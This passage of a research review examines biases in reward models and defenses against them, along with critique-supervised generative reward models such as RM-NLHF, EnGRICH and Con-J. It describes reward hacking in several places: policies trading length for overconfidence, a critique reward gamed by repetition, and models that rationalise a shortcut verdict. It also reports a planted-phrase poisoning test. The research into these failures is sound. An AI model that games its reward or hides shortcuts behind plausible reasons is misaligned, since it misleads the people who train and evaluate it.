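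Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases with counterfactual training pairs. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, added it to the rejected response, and kept the label. Further training on these pairs reduced the reward model's disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, and its scores on a standard benchmark hardly changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

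The design of the pairs explains the failures. The added feature is always in the losing response, so the pairs train the reward models to penalize lists and contain no information about when a list helps. A consistent penalty is useful against jargon, which the models overvalued. But their preferences about lists already matched people's fairly well, and the new pairs made them penalize lists too heavily.

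### Which biases a simple correction removes

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, audited four recent reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and an older one based on DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they used school math problems, because padding a correct solution leaves it correct. The correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184, and the padded correct ones 477. A model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often with and without the padding.

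The DeBERTa model scored the padded solutions higher, but several of the newer models often scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to discourage verbosity and had evidently overcorrected, at least for mathematics. On RM-Bench, which covers more than mathematics, the elaborate style still tends to score higher, so a single number can't describe a reward model's length bias.

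All five models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with words like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. The models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated bluntly than when it was hedged. In multiple-choice questions, their rewards depended on the position of the correct option.

Fein and colleagues corrected these biases without retraining. Just before its final step, a reward model represents a response as a long list of numbers h, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. To find the direction that represents padding, the researchers averaged h over padded solutions, subtracted the average over concise ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. Calling the result p, they replaced h with

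h − (p·h)p,

which removes everything the model represents along that direction. The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. On general prompts, with a direction computed from similar prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. Similar corrections reduced the penalty on hedging in every model and the position bias in three of them.

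The correction worked on bias both for and against long responses. In the DeBERTa model, it cut the pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.611 to 0.067. In one of the newer models, it raised the correlation from 0.267 to 0.305 because it removed a penalty on long responses. Judging the correction only by whether it lowered the correlation would therefore misclassify this improvement as a failure.

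Sycophancy was much harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model got right on its own and added a suggested answer from the user to the prompt. The table shows how often the model then favored the user's answer. The ideal rate is 0% when the user is wrong and 100% when the user is right.

| Reward model | User wrong (%) | User right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
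| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |

The AllenAI model was the best when the user was right and the second worst when the user was wrong. The linear correction could not reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. This would be expected if the model represents agreement along a single direction, because removing that direction would remove agreement with right users too. A correction can safely remove padding, which is useless in every math solution, but agreement is a fault only when the user is mistaken.

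Fein and colleagues also report a bias toward the style of particular language models. They calculated how probable each response was under one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlation's average size across ten language models was only about 0.1, but for individual models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. They argue that a linear correction is unlikely to work, because style is mixed up with content and the signal has several sources that vary with the prompt. Part of the correlation may be legitimate, since the analysis does not control for quality. If one language model writes better answers, responses that resemble its writing should score higher. Critiques are unlikely to help much with this bias, because few annotators would notice that an answer resembles Qwen's style.

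### When suppressing one bias strengthens another

A reward model can pass an audit for one bias and still train a worse policy. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. As the penalty rose, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly.

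Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the policy earned reward through confidence once it could no longer earn it through length. That is plausible, since the audits show that reward models give confident answers higher scores. But the penalty also discourages hedging directly. At the highest setting, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points, so training would push the policy to drop it even if confidence did not affect the reward model's score. Shorter answers may also leave less room to work out a fact. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the penalty caused harm than of how it did so.

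Length can also correlate with sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users judged to have behaved badly. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty would therefore tend to favor sycophancy in such conversations, although sycophancy did not increase significantly in the training experiment.

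Extra length in a response may well be useful, since telling people they were wrong usually takes some explanation. Calculation steps and warnings about side effects also add useful length. Some of the correlation between length and reward reflects this kind of content, so a defense that removes the whole correlation makes the reward model worse. A smaller length penalty doesn't generally solve the problem, because it still penalizes useful words as well as padding.

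Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can reliably distinguish a successful fix from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the test includes the true quality of every response, because the outcome also depends on the policy. Suppose a corrected reward model ignores length but still rewards confidence. Its test scores are the same whichever policy is trained against it, but a policy whose answers hardly vary in confidence can raise its reward only by improving the content, while one that can easily sound more certain will become overconfident.

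To rule out substitution, where another spurious feature replaces the original one, it is enough to optimize a policy against the corrected reward and then measure the quality of its output along with the other spurious features. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published defenses, and the results reported for them were never sufficient to rule this out. For twelve defenses, the policy's output did improve, but the evaluations did not cover every feature that might have replaced the original.

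One retested defense estimates the typical reward at each length and subtracts it. On a set of general prompts, it cut the average size of the pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, the four newest reward models all penalized length after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On math problems, one model's accuracy in picking the best of several solutions fell by 3.6 points.

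### Defenses that need no critiques

Li and colleagues intervene during training. Their method, DIR, adds a term to the usual preference loss, so that the reward model in effect maximizes

I(verdict; prompt and responses) − λ · I(verdict; b),

where b is the unwanted feature, such as which response is longer, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In practice, a small second network tries to guess b from the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two responses, and the reward model pays a penalty when the guess succeeds. Unlike a correlation, this can detect relationships that aren't linear.

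DIR modestly lowered the correlation between length and reward, from 0.533 to 0.468. It had better results in policy training, where a Llama policy trained with the DIR reward model averaged 66.2% across nine benchmarks, compared with 63.3% with a public reward model trained on the same preference data. The DIR-trained policy's answers averaged 679 tokens, down from 754 before training.

A planted phrase barely reduced DIR's accuracy. Li and colleagues inserted "Yes, you are right." into 80% of the training data, putting it in the preferred response 70% of the time. An ordinary reward model then scored 86.4% on normal test pairs and 79.7% when the phrase appeared in the worse response. The DIR model scored 87.2% and 86.2%. But a fixed phrase is much easier to detect than agreement with a mistaken claim, so this is weak evidence about how DIR would handle the kind of sycophancy in Fein and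 colleagues' table.

Shinoda and colleagues instead change the reward model while it is running. They find neurons whose activity tracks one of five surface features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks, and hold each of those neurons at its median activity. The table compares this method, on two reward models, with a simple length penalty and with the defense that subtracts the typical reward at each length. The last column is the easy accuracy minus the hard accuracy on RM-Bench.

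| Reward model | Defense | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 41.0 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 32.8 |
| GRM | Subtracting typical reward | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 2.6 |
| GRM | Fixing neurons | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 38.6 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 38.6 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 22.8 |
| FsfairX | Subtracting typical reward | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | −20.4 |
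| FsfairX | Fixing neurons | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 39.9 |

A model that ignored style would do equally well on all three kinds of comparison, so if style was raising easy accuracy, removing the bias has to lower it. Shinoda and colleagues treat that drop as a drawback and credit their method with avoiding it. Judged by the gap between easy and hard accuracy, fixing the neurons removed almost none of the bias. Subtracting the typical reward removed nearly all of it from GRM, but in FsfairX it produced a bias toward plainer responses. That FsfairX result has the highest hard accuracy in the table, so it would look like the best one to anyone who checked only hard accuracy.

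Fixing the neurons did help when the reward models labeled data for training another model. With GRM's labels, it raised a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate from 37.5% to 41.9%. The length penalty raised that rate further, to 44.5%, but lowered the unadjusted win rate.

BiasReducer, a method by Liu and colleagues, edits only the weights in the reward model's final sum. It learns a separate correction for each of several attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and limits each correction's strength so that accuracy on ordinary preferences falls by no more than a set amount. On a new dataset, it applies the corrections for the attributes that most affect the rewards there, without needing to know which responses people preferred.

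Averaged over the five reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. On a set of human preferences chosen because style and preference conflict, it rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is chance level. A model can score higher on both tests by penalizing elaborate style, so they can't show whether the corrections went too far.

The policy results are more informative. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models with one of the reward models, before and after editing it, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the output.

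| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

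This is close to the kind of evidence that Lamparth and colleagues ask for, because it follows several features in the output of a trained policy. But the table doesn't cover confidence or factual accuracy, the features that got worse under the length penalty. It also doesn't show whether the policies still agreed with users who were right, which is where Fein and colleagues' linear correction failed.

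*From Constitutions to Control* instead builds the reward from named qualities with visible weights. A larger penalty on sycophancy made the trained models' ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for a type of text left out of training. Some dependence remained, partly because the sycophancy scores were imprecise.

All these defenses need somebody to name the feature first. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by training a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. They then test each explanation by editing the responses. For example, if the explanation is that the higher-scoring response opens with a summary, they remove that summary and add one to the start of the lower-scoring response. The explanation passes if the reward falls for the response that lost the summary and rises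 for the one that gained it.

For FsfairX, only 48.4% of the best explainer's explanations passed a direct test, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's. The explanations that describe behavior unrelated to quality then guide the writing of new training pairs, with the unwanted behavior always added to the rejected response. These pairs therefore have the same drawback as Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs.

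### What critiques would have to add

Existing defenses can already reduce a reward model's general preference for length or formatting. Critiques could add judgments about individual cases, for example that a paragraph repeats the answer, or that the response should agree with the user because the user is right. A reward model that learned these judgments should favor agreement less often when the user is wrong and no less often when the user is right, which the linear correction could not achieve. On RM-Bench, the gap between easy and hard accuracy should shrink toward zero without becoming negative, while normal accuracy holds steady or improves.

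To check whether critiques also help with features nobody has listed, researchers would have to train policies with the resulting reward and measure the confidence and factual accuracy of their responses as well as the length.

The defenses above use ordinary preference labels, sometimes with machine-written rewrites. Human critiques take annotators far longer to produce, so a fair test would compare critique supervision with both a reward model that uses one of these defenses and one that uses none.

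## Reward models trained to match human critiques

In 2026, three teams trained generative reward models to reproduce the reasons HelpSteer3's annotators gave, and compared them with models trained only on the annotators' verdicts. Two teams at Alibaba published their methods in January and February, and the third team retested those methods in October and introduced its own. All three report better critiques and more accurate verdicts, but none tested directly whether the reward models relied less on length, style or flattery.

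### Why a two-way verdict rewards bad reasons

Suppose a reward model finds the real reason for the preference in 60% of pairs, judges those pairs correctly, and guesses on the rest. If half of its guesses are right, it is right on 80% of pairs, and a quarter of its correct verdicts are guesses. Outcome-only training still gives those guesses full reward.

If the longer response is preferred in 60% of the pairs, a model that picks the longer response whenever it has found no better reason is right 84% of the time, compared with 80% if it guesses at random in those cases. Training will therefore favor this shortcut over random guessing, regardless of the critique's content.

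*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang et al.) measured how often models reach the correct verdict with a poor critique. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare models' critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques. When the verdict was correct, the critique failed to match the human reasons 26% of the time for Gemini itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reward model with outcome-only training. On math problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare. The percentages for critiques probably overstate how often they are poor, because a critique can differ from the annotator's and still be sound.

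One example compares two responses about the causes of the French Revolution. The better response listed several causes, while the other mainly blamed a weak king. The human annotator criticized the second response as inaccurate. The reward model also chose the first response, but its critique described both as factually correct and cited the first one's structure and comprehensiveness, reasons that would favor almost any longer answer.

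### RM-NLHF and the core points

The method in that paper, RM-NLHF, gives a bonus for critiques that resemble the human one. GPT-5 mini reads both critiques and extracts their core points, the reasons strong enough to decide the choice by themselves. Two points match if they make the same claim about the same response. The similarity S is the F1 score of these matches, which combines the share of the model's points that match with the share of the human's points that the model found. The reward is

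- −1 if the output has the wrong format,
- 0 if the verdict is wrong,
- 1 if the verdict is right and S is at most 0.5,
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and S is above 0.5,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. If the annotator and the model each make three core points and share two, S is 2/3 and the model gets the bonus. If the annotator found a fatal error, only that error counts on the human side. A critique that names the error and one other core point still scores 2/3, but one that names it among three scores exactly 1/2 and gets no bonus. The rule therefore discourages models from listing every fault they can think of.

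Asking a language model to compare a critique with a human's worked much better than asking it whether the critique was sound. In a small sample of 49 critiques that the researchers labeled by hand, GPT-5 mini agreed with their labels 24 times when it judged soundness directly and 42 times when it compared the critique's core points with those of the human critique. The annotator's reasons evidently contained information that GPT-5 mini couldn't reliably work out from the responses.

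The critique reward introduced new shortcuts. An early version measured only how many human points the model found, so the model learned to make too many points. With F1 and long training, it learned to repeat the same critique. Its outputs became very long, and the critique reward rose while the verdicts got worse. Wang and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 mini to check for repetition first and score repetitive critiques zero.

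Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the others, a model called MetaRM reads the question, the two responses and the reward model's critique, and predicts the reward. MetaRM is trained on the pairs with human critiques and keeps learning as the reward model changes. In a smaller experiment, the researchers withheld the human critiques for half of the HelpSteer3 pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 61.7% across seven benchmarks when those pairs had only verdict rewards, 62.7% with a MetaRM trained once at the start, and 63.6% with a MetaRM that kept learning.

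MetaRM is also a reward model, so it can learn shortcuts too. For example, it might treat a harsh tone as a sign of a good critique. The version that was trained only once became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed. It may have relied on superficial features of the early critiques, but the new kinds of critique may also have been harder to score for other reasons.

The fairest comparison in the main experiment is between the 7-billion-parameter RM-NLHF model trained with the critique bonus and the same model trained without it, on the same data and settings. The paper reports an average of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it, but the seven benchmark scores with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2. All seven scores were higher with the bonus, by between 0.4 points on a creative-writing benchmark and 3.2 on RewardBench 2. RM-NLHF also beat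 two public generative reward models of the same size by at least 4.5 points, but those models had different training data. RM-NLHF's data included OffsetBias, a dataset designed to counter the biases of language-model judges. Three public scalar reward models with 8 billion parameters did better than RM-NLHF, averaging between 65.7% and 68.7%.

The model trained with the bonus also used a wider vocabulary in its critiques of the validation pairs, with 4,436 different adjectives and verbs compared with 1,633 for the model trained on verdicts alone. Words such as "incorrect", "unrelated" and "unusable" became more common, while "comprehensive", "clear", "engaging" and "detailed" became less common. This change is desirable if the words reflect what decided the verdict.

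Wang and colleagues then used each reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. Averaged over four language-model judges, the policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3% of comparisons, the other policy won 39.4%, and the rest were ties. The margin ranged from about 5 to 23 percentage points, depending on the judge. The RM-NLHF policy also wrote shorter responses, so longer answers can't explain its advantage.

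### Matching reasons one by one

RM-NLHF still gives a reward of 1 to a correct verdict with a bad critique. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team use a stricter reward that gives such a verdict 0.

Their method first has GPT-5 split the annotators' comments on a pair of responses into single, specific points. GPT-5 keeps only points about faults and drops anything vague or subjective. In one example, a user insists that a British minister admitted Margaret Thatcher had hypnotized him. The annotators preferred the second response, and GPT-5 kept three complaints about the first: it speculated without evidence that another minister had called himself "mesmerized", didn't correct the user's false claim, and digressed into metaphor. GPT-5 dropped the comment that the second response was "less subjective".

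The reward model lists its reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. Another language model compares each of these reasons with each human reason and scores the match from 0 to 1. The method then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. One-to-one pairing prevents a broad reason, such as "A contains several errors", from counting as a match for every human reason.

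The pair's rationale consistency is the total divided by the number of human reasons. If two of four human reasons have full matches and a third has a half match, the result is 2.5/4, or about 0.63. The Qwen team tested 19 language models on 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, allowing each model five reasons per pair. The best model averaged only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although the two were about equally accurate. The paper doesn't report how well one annotator's reasons match another's, so 0.4 may be closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

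For training, the team replaced this measure with average precision, which also depends on the order of the reasons. Let n be the number of human reasons, let m(k) be 1 if the model's kth reason has a match and 0 if not, and let P(k) be the share of the model's first k reasons that have matches. The reward is

(1/n) · Σₖ P(k) m(k) if the verdict is right, and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose the annotators gave four reasons. If the model's first, third and fourth reasons match theirs, the precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, so the reward is (1 + 0.67 + 0.75)/4 ≈ 0.60. If its second, fourth and fifth reasons match instead, the reward is (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 = 0.40. The model finds three of the four human reasons both times, but the second reward is lower because the matching reasons are ranked lower. Either reward would be zero if the model's verdict were wrong.

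All three teams trained with GRPO, in which the model judges each pair several times, here eight, and training reinforces the attempts that earn more than the group's average. Suppose one attempt reaches the right verdict with good reasons, three reach it with reasons that match nothing, and four reach the wrong verdict. The table shows how far each attempt's reward is above or below the average, assuming λ is 0.5 and the good reasons earn an average precision of 0.60.

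| Attempt | Outcome-only | RM-NLHF | Average precision × verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, good reasons | +0.50 | +0.94 | +0.53 |
| Right verdict, bad reasons | +0.50 | +0.44 | −0.08 |
| Wrong verdict | −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.08 |

RM-NLHF still reinforces the lucky verdicts, though less than the well-argued one. The stricter reward discourages them as much as it does wrong verdicts.

Unlike RM-NLHF's F1 score, average precision never penalizes a model for adding reasons to the end of its list. A model with matches at ranks 1, 3 and 4 could keep listing reasons until it matched the last human reason at rank 20, which would raise its reward from 0.60 to 0.65. The Qwen team limited the list to five reasons when testing models but not when training them. However, nearly all of the trained model's reasons cited specific evidence, so there is no sign that it padded its lists with weak ones.

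### Results of the stricter reward

The team trained each of two model sizes both with the combined reward and with outcome-only training, keeping everything else the same. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell right from wrong answers to difficult questions, and RM-Bench tests whether it favors correctness over style. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, chat only | JudgeBench |
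|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | Outcome-only | 83.6 | 72.3 | 70.0 |
| 14B | Combined | 86.7 | 75.7 | 79.1 |
| 30B | Outcome-only | 84.9 | 68.7 | 75.7 |
| 30B | Combined | 87.1 | 74.9 | 82.0 |

Both models improved, especially on JudgeBench. But on the HelpSteer3 training data, the two rewards produced almost the same agreement with the annotators' verdicts. Dropping a shortcut could produce this pattern, since a shortcut works on the training data and fails elsewhere. A model that had learned to check answers more carefully could also gain more on difficult benchmarks than on noisy human preferences.

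Outcome-only training made the reasons worse. DeepSeek-R1 labeled the flaws in each reason, and one-sided praise, which credits one response without comparing it to the other, rose from 17.8% of reasons before training to 62.0% after it. With the combined reward, it fell to 0.05%. The method accounts for part of that drop, because GPT-5 had kept only faults from the human comments, so a reason that only praised a response had almost no chance of matching them.

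Reasons that concerned only format, length or tone also became more common with outcome-only training. The combined reward, which adds critique supervision, kept their share at about the level before training but did not clearly reduce it.

In one example, about a tool that converts old Python code, the annotators said that one response recommended a command-line option that does not do what the user wanted. The model trained only on outcomes labeled that option correct, while the model trained with the combined reward identified wrong options in both responses. This example suggests that the second model had learned to check facts as well as write more specific criticism.

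The improvement in the reasons carried over only weakly to other material. The team collected a second set of human reasons from different annotators for 207 pairs of creative-writing responses. The table shows rationale consistency on both sets.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Outcome-only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Combined | 0.372 | 0.253 |

The combined reward raised consistency by 12 points on HelpSteer3 but by only 1.4 points on creative writing, where it beat outcome-only training mostly because outcome-only training lowered consistency. Learning the reasons that HelpSteer3's annotators give evidently differs from learning to find good reasons in general.

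The largest gain in policy training was in creative writing. Wang and colleagues trained a policy with each version of the 30B reward model and tested the policies on Arena-Hard v2, where a language model judges the responses. The creative-writing score was 41.1% before this training, 62.0% after training with the outcome-only reward model, and 69.1% with the combined one. On hard prompts, the two trained policies scored 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping margins of error. The team attributes the creative-writing gain to prompts that often contain requirements, such as a word limit, that a careless judge overlooks. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't report response length, and the language-model judge may have the same stylistic biases as the reward model.

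The team also tried rewarding only the model's reasons. The model then gave verdicts that contradicted them, so good reasons evidently did not ensure a matching verdict.

### EnGRICH

Human critiques are scarce, so later work tries to get more out of each one or to do without them. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026), for example, checks a reward model's reasoning against reference rationales. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) instead uses a limited number of human critiques to train a model that can identify what a good critique of any pair of responses should mention. Its training data contain 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 pairs with only preference labels.

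EnGRICH uses two auxiliary models during training. A rubric generator reads the question and the two responses and lists one to five key points, such as a wrong multiplication in response B. It first learns from rubrics that a larger language model derived from the human critiques. A verifier then checks the reward model's critique against each key point and decides whether the critique covers it, omits it or gets it wrong. With m points covered, u omitted and e wrong, the critique's score is

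q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e),

and a right verdict earns 1 + 0.5q. A critique that covers three of five points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9 ≈ 0.67. If it had omitted the last point instead of getting it wrong, it would have scored 6/8 = 0.75. A false claim about a key point therefore costs more than silence.

The rubric generator keeps learning during training. On pairs with human critiques, it is rewarded when its rubrics rank the reward model's critiques in the same order as the human-derived rubric, with correct verdicts always above incorrect ones. On the other pairs, it is rewarded when its rubrics score critiques with correct verdicts higher than those with incorrect ones.

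The rubrics also help when all eight attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict. Normally the model learns nothing from such a group, because every attempt earns the same reward. EnGRICH picks one of the failed critiques, shows the model which key points the critique missed or got wrong, and prompts it for a revision without revealing the right answer. If the new verdict is right, the revision replaces the original and the model learns from it.

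Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with EnGRICH, with outcome-only GRPO and with their own versions of the two earlier methods. They also removed parts of EnGRICH one at a time. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks. For EnGRICH and its variants, the last column gives the share of Gemma's correct verdicts whose critiques did not match the human core points.

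| Training | Qwen, accuracy (%) | Gemma, accuracy (%) | Gemma, unmatched critiques (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 65.9 | 67.4 | – |
| Average precision × verdict | 65.9 | 66.6 | – |
| RM-NLHF | 66.2 | 67.2 | – |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 | 17.1 |
| without the critique score | 66.9 | 68.2 | 25.8 |
| without guided revision | 68.3 | 69.3 | 19.9 |
| with a frozen rubric generator | 66.2 | 66.7 | 23.0 |
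| with rubrics only on pairs with human critiques | 67.2 | 67.4 | 22.1 |

EnGRICH was about 3 points more accurate than outcome-only training on both models. The two earlier methods did no better than outcome-only training, or only marginally better, so the first comparison by another team did not reproduce their earlier gains. This is weaker evidence against the average-precision reward, which needs human critiques and so trained on only 12,000 pairs, while outcome-only training and RM-NLHF used all 60,000. Li and colleagues also used smaller models than the Qwen team and trained only small add-on sets of weights. They had more reason to tune their own method than the others, and they give no margins of error.

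The last two rows suggest that the human critiques did little by themselves. When the reward model learned from rubrics only on pairs with human critiques, its average was 1.3 points above outcome-only training for Qwen and no higher for Gemma. When the rubric generator was frozen after learning from the human critiques, the average was 0.3 points above outcome-only training for Qwen and 0.8 below for Gemma. Most of the benefit came from continuing to train the rubric generator and from applying its rubrics to pairs without critiques.

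Better critiques also sometimes came with less accurate verdicts. With a frozen rubric generator, Gemma wrote fewer unmatched critiques than it did without the critique score (23.0% against 25.8%), but its verdicts were less accurate (66.7% against 68.2%). Qwen's results followed the same pattern, with smaller differences. Differences of this size could be due to chance, but they are a reason not to judge a reward model by the quality of its critiques.

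The pattern in policy training was similar. Li and colleagues used the Gemma reward models to train a small Qwen policy and measured how often a judge preferred its creative writing to a reference. The rate was 15.2% before training and rose to 19.2% with the outcome-only reward model, 18.9% with the average-precision one, 19.7% with RM-NLHF and 21.4% with EnGRICH. The Qwen team had found a 7-point advantage over outcome-only training, but Li and colleagues did not. On AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for response length, EnGRICH's policy scored 42.8%, and the other three trained policies scored between 40.2% and 40.5%.

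### What the experiments leave untested

If a reward model used to cite a response's comprehensiveness and now cites a factual error, it may have stopped relying on length. Alternatively, it may have learned which reasons earn reward while its verdicts still depend partly on length. Distinguishing these explanations requires tests that vary the shortcut (here, length) or controls that vary the critiques. The table shows which of these each paper includes.

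| Method | Shuffled critiques | RM-Bench by style | Test of length | Test of sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | No | RM-Bench not used | Length of policy's responses | No |
| Average precision × verdict | No | Scores by subject only | No | No |
| EnGRICH | No | Overall score only | Length-adjusted policy score | No |

RM-NLHF leaves out RM-Bench because RM-NLHF's starting models are newer than the benchmark and might have seen it in training. The other two papers report RM-Bench scores averaged over all nine style pairings, which include easy, normal and hard comparisons. The Qwen team's 30B model gained 2.2 points on this average, which doesn't show whether it relied less on style. If it gained 2.2 points on each kind of comparison, it got better at finding errors but relied on style as much as before. If the whole gain came from the hard comparisons, accuracy there rose by 6.6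 points and the model relied on style less.

The 30B model averaged 87.1%, so it must have got at least 61.3% of the hard comparisons right, even if it got every easy and normal one right. For the outcome-only version, the minimum is 54.7%. The gap between easy and hard accuracy could be anything from zero to 39 points with the combined reward, and from zero to 45 with the outcome-only version. Li and colleagues ran all nine pairings for each prompt, so they could publish the accuracy at each difficulty level without new experiments.

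A model could still learn a shortcut from these rewards. If an annotator preferred the padded kettle answer and wrote that it was more detailed and that the short answer didn't number its steps, GPT-5 would drop the first reason as vague and keep the second. The model would then get the combined reward for choosing the padded answer and pointing out the unnumbered steps. A model could learn from many such pairs to pick the longer response and then look for a real fault in the shorter one. Its reasons would be specific and true but wouldn't mention length. The Qwen team's training prompt may even encourage this, since the model has to predict which response expert annotators will favor and can use any criteria.

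EnGRICH has related weaknesses. Its critique score counts only the key points in the rubric, so a critique can add that B is more thorough without lowering its score. On the 48,000 pairs without human critiques, the rubric generator is rewarded for key points that separate right verdicts from wrong ones. If the labels favor longer responses, a key point that credits the longer response with covering more ground would separate them well. Guided revision could make matters worse for a mislabeled pair. If all eight attempts correctly chose the short kettle answer, EnGRICH would count them as failures, generate a revision, and keep it only if the new verdict favored the padded answer.

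A shuffled-critique control would not work well here, although it separated the effect of content from the effect of extra text in the older experiments. The models in those experiments had to write the shuffled explanations, so they still had something to learn from them. If the critiques came from unrelated pairs, RM-NLHF's bonus would almost never apply, and the method would become outcome-only training. The average-precision reward would be zero for nearly every attempt, so the model would learn almost nothing.

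A better control would give the reward model credit for any specific fault it correctly identified, whether or not the annotator had mentioned it. If that worked as well, the annotators' choice of reasons would not matter much, and the gains would come from teaching the model to look for errors. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, a general list of sentiment words did almost as well as individual highlights for a similar reason. In the closest experiment in the three papers, Li and colleagues gave EnGRICH 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 human critiques. Accuracy and critique quality rose with the number of critiques, so the critiques contributed something. But with no critiques, the auxiliary models also started without any training for their tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the annotators' knowledge.

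The two length measurements concern the policies rather than the reward models, but they are still useful because a reward model that strongly prefers length should produce a wordy policy. RM-NLHF's policy wrote less than the one trained on verdicts alone, and EnGRICH's advantage remained after adjusting for length. But Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty also produced shorter responses, and those were more confident and contained more factual errors. Neither the RM-NLHF paper nor *EnGRICH* measures the policy's confidence or its accuracy on open-ended factual questions.

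Some of the human critiques contain the information a model would need to avoid these shortcuts. In another of the Qwen team's examples, about the plot of a television series, one of the points kept from the annotators is that a response was too wordy because it included irrelevant material and repeated itself. In the Thatcher example, the annotators faulted a response for leaving the user's false claim unchallenged. To match that point, a reward model has to identify the claim as false. GPT-5 matched all three human reasons here, while DeepSeek-R1 matched none and preferred the response that speculated. But the Qwen team doesn't say how many of its pairs contain a complaint of this kind. A model trained on such complaints might also learn to favor any response that contradicts the user, so a test would have to include cases where the user is right.

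## Reward models trained on rationales written by models

A language model can write a reason for any preference label in seconds. If reward models learn as much from those reasons as from human ones, the gains from human critiques depend little on what the annotators knew. This is plausible because, in experiments with classifiers, explanations written by GPT-3 gave most of the benefit that human explanations gave against planted spurious cues.

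The model is usually given the label before it writes the rationale, so it can write a persuasive rationale for the padded kettle answer even if the label is wrong.

### Con-J and its own judgments

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, trained Con-J, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on judgments it had written itself. The untrained model wrote eight judgments for each pair of responses, each with a rationale followed by a verdict. To get arguments for both sides, the team also told the model which response was better, once truthfully and once falsely, and asked it to explain why. They then paired correct judgments with incorrect ones and trained the model to favor the correct ones. Correctness depended only on whether the verdict matched the preference label, and nobody checked the rationales before training.

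Most of the improvement came from contrasting right judgments with wrong ones. On the team's text-creation data, the untrained model was 53.6% accurate. Training it only to imitate right judgments raised accuracy to 54.6%, while the full method raised it to 72.4%. Ye and colleagues suggest that imitation teaches a model to write that an answer has logical errors without teaching it when that is true.

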